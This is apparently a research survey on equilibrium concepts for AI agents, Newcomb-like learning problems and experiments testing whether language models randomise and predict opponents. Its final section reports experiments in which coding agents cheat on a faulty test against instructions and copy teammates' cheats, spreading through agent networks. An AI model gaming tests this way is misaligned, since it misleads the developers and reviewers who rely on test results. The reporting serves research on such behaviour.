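A set of policies and beliefs is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Mutual cooperation between copies can satisfy both. Suppose each agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. Conditional on defecting, each agent is certain that its copy defects too. This remains true as ε shrinks to zero, and Meulemans and colleagues use that limit to define what an agent expects from an action it never takes. Each agent therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, as they predicted, but neither ever tests its belief about defecting.

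An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter about such untested beliefs. All the agents must derive them from one commonly known probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. If a developer requires two agents to share a policy, for instance, the distribution can exclude universes where their policies differ. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution of this kind, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

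These concepts build on philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given the probabilities of the others' actions conditional on that action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one such distribution gives 3/8 each to mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and 1/8 to each of the other two outcomes. A player then faces a cooperator three quarters of the time when it cooperates and a quarter of the time when it defects, and earns 1.5 on average either way.

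A correlated equilibrium also allows the players' actions to depend on each other, but it cannot support cooperation here. An agent that considers disobeying its private signal assumes that the others will still obey theirs, so defecting always earns 1 more.

### Convergence, and what the prior decides

Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for the same kind of repeated game. Each agent's prior must again contain a grain of truth, which here means that it gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself. The prior must also give positive probability to every possible history. Then for any ε above zero, there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, their policies are exact best responses to beliefs within ε of the truth.

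If all the agents start with the same prior, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. If each agent's prior treats its own policy and the others' as independent, the theorem recovers Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues obtain a grain of truth both with reflective oracles, which Wyeth and colleagues used for ordinary Bayesian agents, and with a related construction of their own.

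The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues show this with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same set of deterministic policies. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy from this set defects in each of the first *k* rounds if the other player does too.

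1. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight α*m*ₖ, because one draw has to explain both players' actions.
2. The independent hypothesis has weight (1 − α)*m*ₖ², because two separate draws both have to produce defection.
3. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy, and 1 less if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates as soon as it thinks a copy more likely than not, which happens when α is above *m*ₖ/(1 + *m*ₖ).

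Suppose *m*ₖ = 0.2 + 0.8 · (1/2)^*k*, so that a fifth of the prior's weight is on policies that never stop defecting. The forecast then depends entirely on α:

| Prior belief in a copy (α) | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| 60% | Cooperate from the first round |
| 30% | Defect twice, then cooperate forever |
| 15% | Defect forever |

At α = 30 percent, the agents' belief that they face a copy rises to 42 percent after one round and 52 percent after two. At α = 15 percent, the belief also rises but never reaches 50 percent.

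Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. They also point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would cooperate in the same way if it gave enough weight to an environment that copies its actions. That agent would be wrong about cause and effect, but an observer could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play.

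In more general environments, the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium by itself rules out almost nothing. If agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from those policies would be disastrous.

### How far this is from trained networks

Like embedded agents, large language models can predict their own actions and observations as a single sequence. But they learn by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, whereas the agents in the theorem apply Bayes' rule exactly to one unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues say that training networks to reliably approximate such predictions from a prior that favours simple universes remains an open problem. Their convergence proofs also require forms of planning that language models do not carry out. Developers commonly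 use a predictive model only as the starting point for reinforcement learning, after which the agent need not act on its predictions.

The closest trained agents are probably the self-predicting ones that learned to cooperate in a mixed pool of opponents. Weis and colleagues prove that if such agents stop changing and predict perfectly, they are at a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof does not show that training reaches such a point.

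Shared training may matter even between models that are not copies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven providers. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent of decisions, and a model's provider helped predict how often it cooperated. A model's behaviour is therefore evidence about other models from the same provider, but the study doesn't show that any model uses its own choice as evidence about theirs.

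### Rewards that depend on a predicted policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Its example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may look better. But if thousands of cars always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them, so the experiment gives the wrong answer about what happens once the policy is known.

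The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one opaque box, or that box and a transparent box with a small prize. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. Bell and colleagues assume that the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but cannot foresee its random draws. Let *p* be the probability of taking one box. In their version, taking one box earns 10*p* on average and taking both earns 5 + 10*p*, so the policy as a whole earns

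*p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10, but at any fixed *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. These payoffs are five times those of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy that has the same policy but draws its actions separately.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses earns the most, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that learners that estimate the value of each action, such as Q-learning agents, can converge only to ratifiable policies. The argument is short:

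1. Suppose the agent's policy settles at π.
2. If the agent keeps exploring, its estimates approach the true value of each action under π.
3. As exploration fades, the agent chooses only the actions with the highest estimates.
4. Every action that π uses must therefore have the highest value under π.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles there earns 5 instead of 10. A basic policy-gradient learner has the same problem, because it treats the actions' values as fixed when it adjusts their probabilities. It estimates the effect of raising *p* as 10*p* − (5 + 10*p*) = −5 per unit of *p*, although the true effect is +5. (If an agent stops exploring too early, the theorem weakens, and the agent may settle on one box by luck.)

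The same flaw can stop an agent from randomising when randomising would benefit it. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, action 1 always earns 1 more than action 2, but both lose 100(*p* − 1/2)², where *p* is the probability of action 1. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and earns about 0.5, but the only ratifiable policy is to always take action 1, which earns −24. The mixing claim therefore fails badly here, because a learner that settles will be completely predictable even though this greatly lowers its reward.

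### A case where the only ratifiable policy is mixed

In the Death in Damascus puzzle, an agent chooses between two cities while Death, who can predict its policy, goes where he expects to find it. In Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version, the agent earns 10 if it avoids Death. If Death finds it, it earns 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo.

Let *a* be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo, which is also the probability that Death goes there. The expected rewards are

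Damascus: 10*a*

Aleppo: 10(1 − *a*) + 5*a* = 10 − 5*a*

An agent that always goes to Aleppo earns 5 but would earn 10 by going to Damascus, and one that always goes to Damascus earns 0 but would earn 10 by going to Aleppo, so neither pure policy is ratifiable. A ratifiable policy must mix, which requires both cities to give the same expected reward. This happens when the probability of going to Aleppo is *a* = 2/3. The average reward is then 6.67, the highest any policy can achieve in this game.

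Whether a learner finds the mix depends on how it picks actions. Softmax agents, which choose actions with higher estimated values more often, reliably converged to the mix in simulations if their temperature fell slowly enough. An ε-greedy agent takes its highest-valued action except when it explores, so its policy cannot settle at 2/3.

Its long-run frequencies don't match the mix either. Bell and colleagues prove that, as exploration fades, such an agent's frequencies can settle on a mixture only if the agent would earn the same reward by always taking any one of the actions in it. Always going to Damascus earns 0 and always going to Aleppo earns 5, so this condition fails. If exploration is spread evenly over time, the agent can settle only on choosing Aleppo in nearly every round, with an average reward of about 5. Two agents with the same rewards and the same way of estimating values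 can therefore require different forecasts.

Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is uniform, and proved that softmax agents almost surely fail to converge in it, because learning pushes them away from that policy whenever they come close. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the agent's own probabilities, if losing subtracts ten times as much reward as winning adds. In their simulations, ε-greedy agents kept switching moves, but stayed on each one for longer and longer.

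An obvious remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of separate actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) moves towards this with an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of models. Most trained agents still learn from the rewards of individual actions.

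### What a forecaster should check

The first step is to find out whether the agents share weights, a base model or a training run. If they do, the next is to record both agents' actions in the same situation many times. Two agents that independently show Heads half the time should match in about 50 percent of 1,000 rounds, give or take 3 percentage points. A match rate of 60 percent means something connects their choices. Comparing actions within one situation matters because agents that react to the same observations will agree more often overall even if their draws are independent.

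The next step is to give one agent a new random seed and repeat the test. If the extra matches disappear, the agents were sharing random numbers, and multiplying their probabilities is correct once they have separate seeds. If the matches remain, some other input that both agents receive may be causing them.

It also matters whether opponents can see only the agent's past actions, the network itself, or the network and its seed. In matching pennies, a policy that plays heads or tails with equal probability is safe unless the opponent has the seed.

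Randomising individual actions is not enough to show how a policy will perform if people, predictors or other agents may respond to the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would come out ahead by 5 when actions are randomised, but taking one box would come out ahead by 5 when each policy runs for long enough that others can respond to it. Randomising actions is the better guide to what an ordinary learner will end up doing, while running each policy for longer shows which one the learner's developer should want.

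## Testing whether language models randomise and model opponents

Companies increasingly leave decisions to language models in settings where being predictable can be costly, such as when to hold a sale or which accounts to audit. For these agents, an experimenter can test the equilibrium model as three separate questions:

- Does the model choose the right odds for each action?
- Does it act with the odds it has chosen?
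- Does it correctly predict its opponent?

If a model produces the right odds but can't sample from them, it needs only a source of random numbers. That source won't help if the odds are wrong, because the model will use it to sample from the wrong odds.

### Choosing the odds

Foster tested six models on asymmetric matching pennies. Three have public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles with Row's prize multiplier *k* set to 2, 4 and 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every *k*, and Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*.

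The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed both players' payoffs, without mentioning equilibrium or randomising. Every decision began a new conversation. Language models tend to favour certain letters and positions in a list, so Foster wrote 12 versions of each game, varying the letters that stood for the actions and their order. Each model with public weights gave 40 replies per version and each commercial model gave 10, at hypothetical basic prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

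When the models reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at *k* = 8, where the equilibrium is 50 percent. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 percent of the human subjects did the same. Multiplying every prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points.

Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku in full. The model worked out its equilibrium mix correctly in 45 of them but argued for a single action in all 48, so a lack of game theory doesn't explain the failure. One Gemma reply compared equilibrium play to flipping a coin, then said "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

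This is an example of the indifference puzzle. When both actions have the same expected payoff, a model that has to name one must break the tie somehow, and choosing the action with the larger prize is an obvious way to do it.

Gemini's replies also show that one copy of a model can fail to predict another. As Row, Gemini usually assumed that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would play Top for the large prize, so it played Right every time. If two copies met at *k* = 8, about 99 percent of rounds would therefore end in Top-Right. Column would have predicted Row correctly, but Row would earn 1 in those rounds instead of the 2 it could have earned by playing Bottom.

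### When an even split hides pure play

At *k* = 2, Gemma, playing as Row, always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so it played Top in exactly half of its 1,440 replies, which matches the equilibrium frequency. An opponent who knew the prompt's wording could have predicted every choice.

A better test is to compare separate replies to the same prompt. Two fair coin tosses agree half the time. Any two of Gemma's replies agreed in this game, and the other models' replies agreed 94 to 100 percent of the time.

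Some of the variation in other conditions was real. As Column at *k* = 8, Haiku played Left in 16.7 percent of replies, fairly close to the equilibrium's 12.5 percent. Two replies to the same prompt agreed 73 percent of the time, about as often as independent draws at Haiku's rate would. Yet each reply that Foster read gave a definite reason for its choice. Replies that chose Right cited its larger equilibrium probability, and those that chose Left cited the players' joint earnings.

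This resembles Harsanyi's purification, in which private reasons take the place of coin tosses. The opponent can't see which line of reasoning a reply will follow, so the choice is hard to predict. But nothing seems to keep the proportions of the choices at their equilibrium values. The equilibrium probability of Left halves between *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, while Haiku's share of Left choices fell only from 19.4 to 16.7 percent.

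### Carrying out prescribed odds

To test execution alone, Foster removed the game and told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent.

With reasoning, the models almost always chose the more likely letter when the odds were unequal. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never chose the less likely letter in 9,600 combined replies, although following the stated odds would have produced it about 1,660 times. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

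Earlier models had the same problem. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When asked to answer "1" 49 percent of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Models also worked out the right mix for a version of matching pennies but did not play it.

Reasoning may contribute to these failures. Although a language model normally draws each word at random from a list of probabilities, a reasoning model writes out an argument before answering, and the argument usually leads to one answer. In Foster's task, reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with a single correct answer discourages varied responses. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so their experiments can't separate the effect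 of that training from other causes.

Raising the temperature, which makes the draw of each word more random, doesn't solve the problem. Yang and Zhang set Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature and saw essentially no change. In Foster's tests without reasoning, higher temperatures moved choices towards an even split, regardless of the correct odds. When Gemma played Column at *k* = 8, its share of Left rose from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the equilibrium's 12.5 percent.

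### What happens when models see their past choices

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier choices in view. When the prompt asked for even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would have been right at least 80 percent of the time.

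The totals were also too regular to be random, because Gemma kept to a target count for each letter. All 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in only about a quarter of sequences of fair coin tosses. When the prompt asked for a probability of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

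Yang and Zhang found a similar pattern within single replies. When they asked for two answers, each with a 49 percent chance of being "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The average was close to the requested odds, but anyone who saw the first answer could predict the second.

### Giving models a source of randomness

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with 30 percent probability, a model can request a number and pick that letter if the number is below 0.3. The models used the tool in this or an equivalent way in almost every reply to the prescribed-odds task. Average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what sampling noise alone would produce.

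In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and with what odds. The table gives results at *k* = 8, first without the tool and then with it. The last column estimates how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all games and both roles.

| Model | Used the tool as Row | Top as Row | Left as Column | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
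| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% → 55% | 17% → 11% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% → 58% | 23% → 16% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99% → 74% | 2% → 9% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% → 78% | 0% → 0% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 100% → 99% | 15% → 9% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 97% → 53% | 47% → 31% | 56.2% → 13.7% |
| Equilibrium | | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |

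Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at *k* = 2, where the two actions are equally attractive, but in only 7 percent at the higher multipliers. Nemotron used it in most decisions at every *k*, but as Column it still played Left far too often, because the tool helped models follow the odds they chose but did not correct those odds.

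Foster estimated the opponent's gain by splitting the replies to each prompt into two random halves, using one half to pick the opponent's best action and the other to measure that action's payoff. This keeps sampling noise from inflating the estimate. With the tool, the gains were about 4 to 14 percent for four models and not statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna.

However, Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's, and Qwen's gain is detectable mainly because Qwen gave four times as many replies. Foster's upper bounds on a fully informed opponent's gain are 14.3 percent for Haiku and 18.5 percent for Luna, so either model might still be exploitable.

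The opponent's gain can also understate the model's loss, because at higher multipliers one player's gain doesn't equal the other's loss. If Row always plays Top at *k* = 8, a Column player that always responds with Right earns 2 instead of 1.5, or 33 percent more. Row's payoff falls from 1.875 to 1, a loss of 47 percent.

### Randomness from a prompt

Models can also produce usable randomness without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it. For example, to choose Heads with a 30 percent chance, a model could add up the ASCII codes of the string's characters and choose Heads if the total ends in 0, 1 or 2. The string "kQ7" gives 107 + 81 + 55 = 243, which ends in 3, so the model would choose Tails.

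Adding up many characters cancels much of the bias in each one. Suppose each code is odd 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The total of *n* codes is then odd with probability

½[1 − (−0.2)^*n*]

which is already 49.9 percent for four characters. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result and show that certain other calculations work even when the characters depend on one another.

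With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 followed 30–70 odds about as closely as an ordinary random number generator did. It also played 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Only the programs could see the history of play. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero, as it would be under equilibrium play. It did worse when prompted only to choose randomly, and lost consistently when allowed to choose freely.

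The method requires some arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get it wrong. A model may also use only the first character of its string, which brings back the bias in that character. Like Foster's tool, the method helps a model randomise according to given odds, but the right odds must still come from the prompt or the model.

### Deciding when to randomise

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Lingyu Yang (2025) removed the execution problem from the start. The paper uses a game in which two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players choose an unused horse, and the faster one wins a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. If your opponent plays their horses in random order, the pairings are equally random whatever order you choose, so no plan does better than another.

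Before each choice, the program offered each model a randomly selected horse, which it could use or ignore. Yang compared five models from 2025, with ten tournaments for each pair. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, played predictably with every prompt. The three stronger ones used the random suggestions more when they were told in the prompt that doing so was an equilibrium. Because this hint supplies the right odds, the comparison mainly tests whether a model will follow advice to randomise, rather than whether it can discover that it should.

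The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker opponents and won by exploiting those opponents' habits. Someone using only the equilibrium model would count this as a failure to mix, although a pure strategy is a best response to a predictable opponent. Anyone forecasting a model's play therefore needs to know whether it has detected a pattern in its opponent's play.

### Winning without an accurate model of the opponent

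A model's success against an opponent doesn't show that it can predict that opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured success and prediction separately in a hide-and-seek version of matching pennies, where the seeker tries to match the hider's choice.

The main opponents were Bayesian learners of increasing depth. A level-0 opponent estimates how often the model chooses each place. A level-1 opponent assumes that it is playing against a level-0 learner, and a level-2 opponent also considers level-1 learners. Since these opponents are programs, the researchers knew their exact beliefs and the probability of each next action. They could therefore measure three things:

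- how many points the model won;
- how accurately it forecast the opponent's next action;
- how accurately it reported what the opponent expected *it* to do.

An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the best action because in this game the best action depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50 percent. If the opponent will choose the left place with probability 55 percent, forecasts of 51 and 99 percent lead to the same choice.

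Tossing a coin every round would average zero points against any opponent. Against a level-2 opponent, Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 13.0 points per 50-round match as seeker and 16.1 as hider, so it won about 37 percent of rounds as seeker and 34 percent as hider. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version lost fewer points in both roles.

Training a 7-billion-parameter version on recorded games labelled with the best actions raised its score against this opponent by 15.8 points per match as seeker, to +2.3, and by 13.2 points as hider, to −1.2. A second version, trained to write out its strategy as well, also won more. But its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, whereas always answering 50 percent would have given 0.052. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant guess.

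Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model directly on the opponents' true action probabilities. The error was 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Leaving this information out of half the training examples reduced the error from 0.052 to 0.034, but made forecasts for the level-0 opponent worse.

GPT-5.4 was also better at using information about its opponents than at inferring it. When given the opponents' exact updating rules, it made 96 percent of its forecasts to within 0.001 of the true probability. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from play, its reports of those beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. Giving it the correct beliefs raised its rate of choosing the best action from 66.7 to 96.3 percent.

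These figures for rules and supplied beliefs each cover 54 decisions from six matches. Supplying the beliefs also makes the problem much easier, since a hider that knows where the seeker expects it to go can choose the other place. Even so, the results show that the weakness is in inferring beliefs from play, a step the equilibrium model assumes players can do.

Structured prompts may help language models predict opponents. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model build an explicit diagram of how an opponent's observations lead to its actions, revise it after each move, and use it to make predictions. The method outperformed other prompting methods in several games.

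### Would training against opponents change the result?

Foster's game and Yang and Zhang's tests gave the models a single choice and no feedback. The models had also not trained on these games against these opponents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would play after reinforcement learning on many repetitions of these games.

A reinforcement learning run by Xie and colleagues suggests that the training opponents matter. After 600 updates on recorded games, the model won 38.3 points per match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. It roughly broke even against the level-2 learner, and lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. Xie and colleagues did not run a matched test before training, so the gain from reinforcement learning is unknown, but the final model was clearly not playing an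 equilibrium strategy.

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small models on Kuhn poker, a three-card game whose equilibrium requires some random bluffing and calling. They first trained each model to imitate expert strategies, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for losing to a set of exploiting opponents.

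| Stage | Exploiters' advantage over Gemma 4 E4B | Exploiters' advantage over Qwen 3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.211 | 0.705 |
| After imitation | 0.000 | 0.347 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 75 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| End of training | 0.000 | 0.847 |

Arumugam and colleagues interpret the zeros as convergence to the mixed equilibrium. But the exploiters were a fixed set, and a newly trained opponent might find other weaknesses. A more direct test would compare how often the model bluffs with the equilibrium rate, at which the second player bets with the lowest card a third of the time after the first player checks. Qwen's relapse shows that the last checkpoint may be the most exploitable.

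It is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Gemma reached zero through imitation alone. In the published pseudocode, the penalty is the same for every attempt in a group, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Elsewhere, the text describes a penalty that varies between attempts, which would avoid this problem.

The opponents did not learn, so this was not self-play. Other researchers have trained language models by self-play, but they mainly report other measures. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses two-player zero-sum games to improve reasoning on other tasks. *MARSHAL* (2025) uses strategic games, including Kuhn poker, and reports average returns and scores on general benchmarks. An average return can match the equilibrium value even when play is completely predictable, as matching pennies shows.

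*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses training closer to what the equilibrium model describes. A Qwen2.5-7B model first imitates 5,000 decisions from an equilibrium solver, then learns by playing both sides of the game. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, typically the original one. In the small games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, agents came closer to equilibrium when they were pulled more strongly towards uniform play. Pulling agents towards a language model that already favours one action could instead move them further from equilibrium.

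We therefore don't yet know whether self-play teaches language models to randomise. A good test would be to train two copies of a model on Foster's game with *k* = 8, then give each final model the same prompt many times and train a new opponent against it.

### Influence by imitation

Language-model agents can also affect one another when their rewards are independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some worked alone and others could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

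Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights did not change during the experiments, so the agents were responding only to what they had read.

A teammate's cheating did not change the reward an agent could get from its own cheating. If every agent already knew its own payoffs, as the equilibrium model usually assumes, there would be no reason for cheating to spread. It may have spread because agents learned from the record what they could get away with. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told in their instructions that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions lacked that sentence.

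But agents also copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat gives agents a working method and also makes cheating seem permitted. Consistent with this, showing lone agents the code for a cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

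Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried an "accepted" label. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

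The effect depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. In a separate experiment, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.
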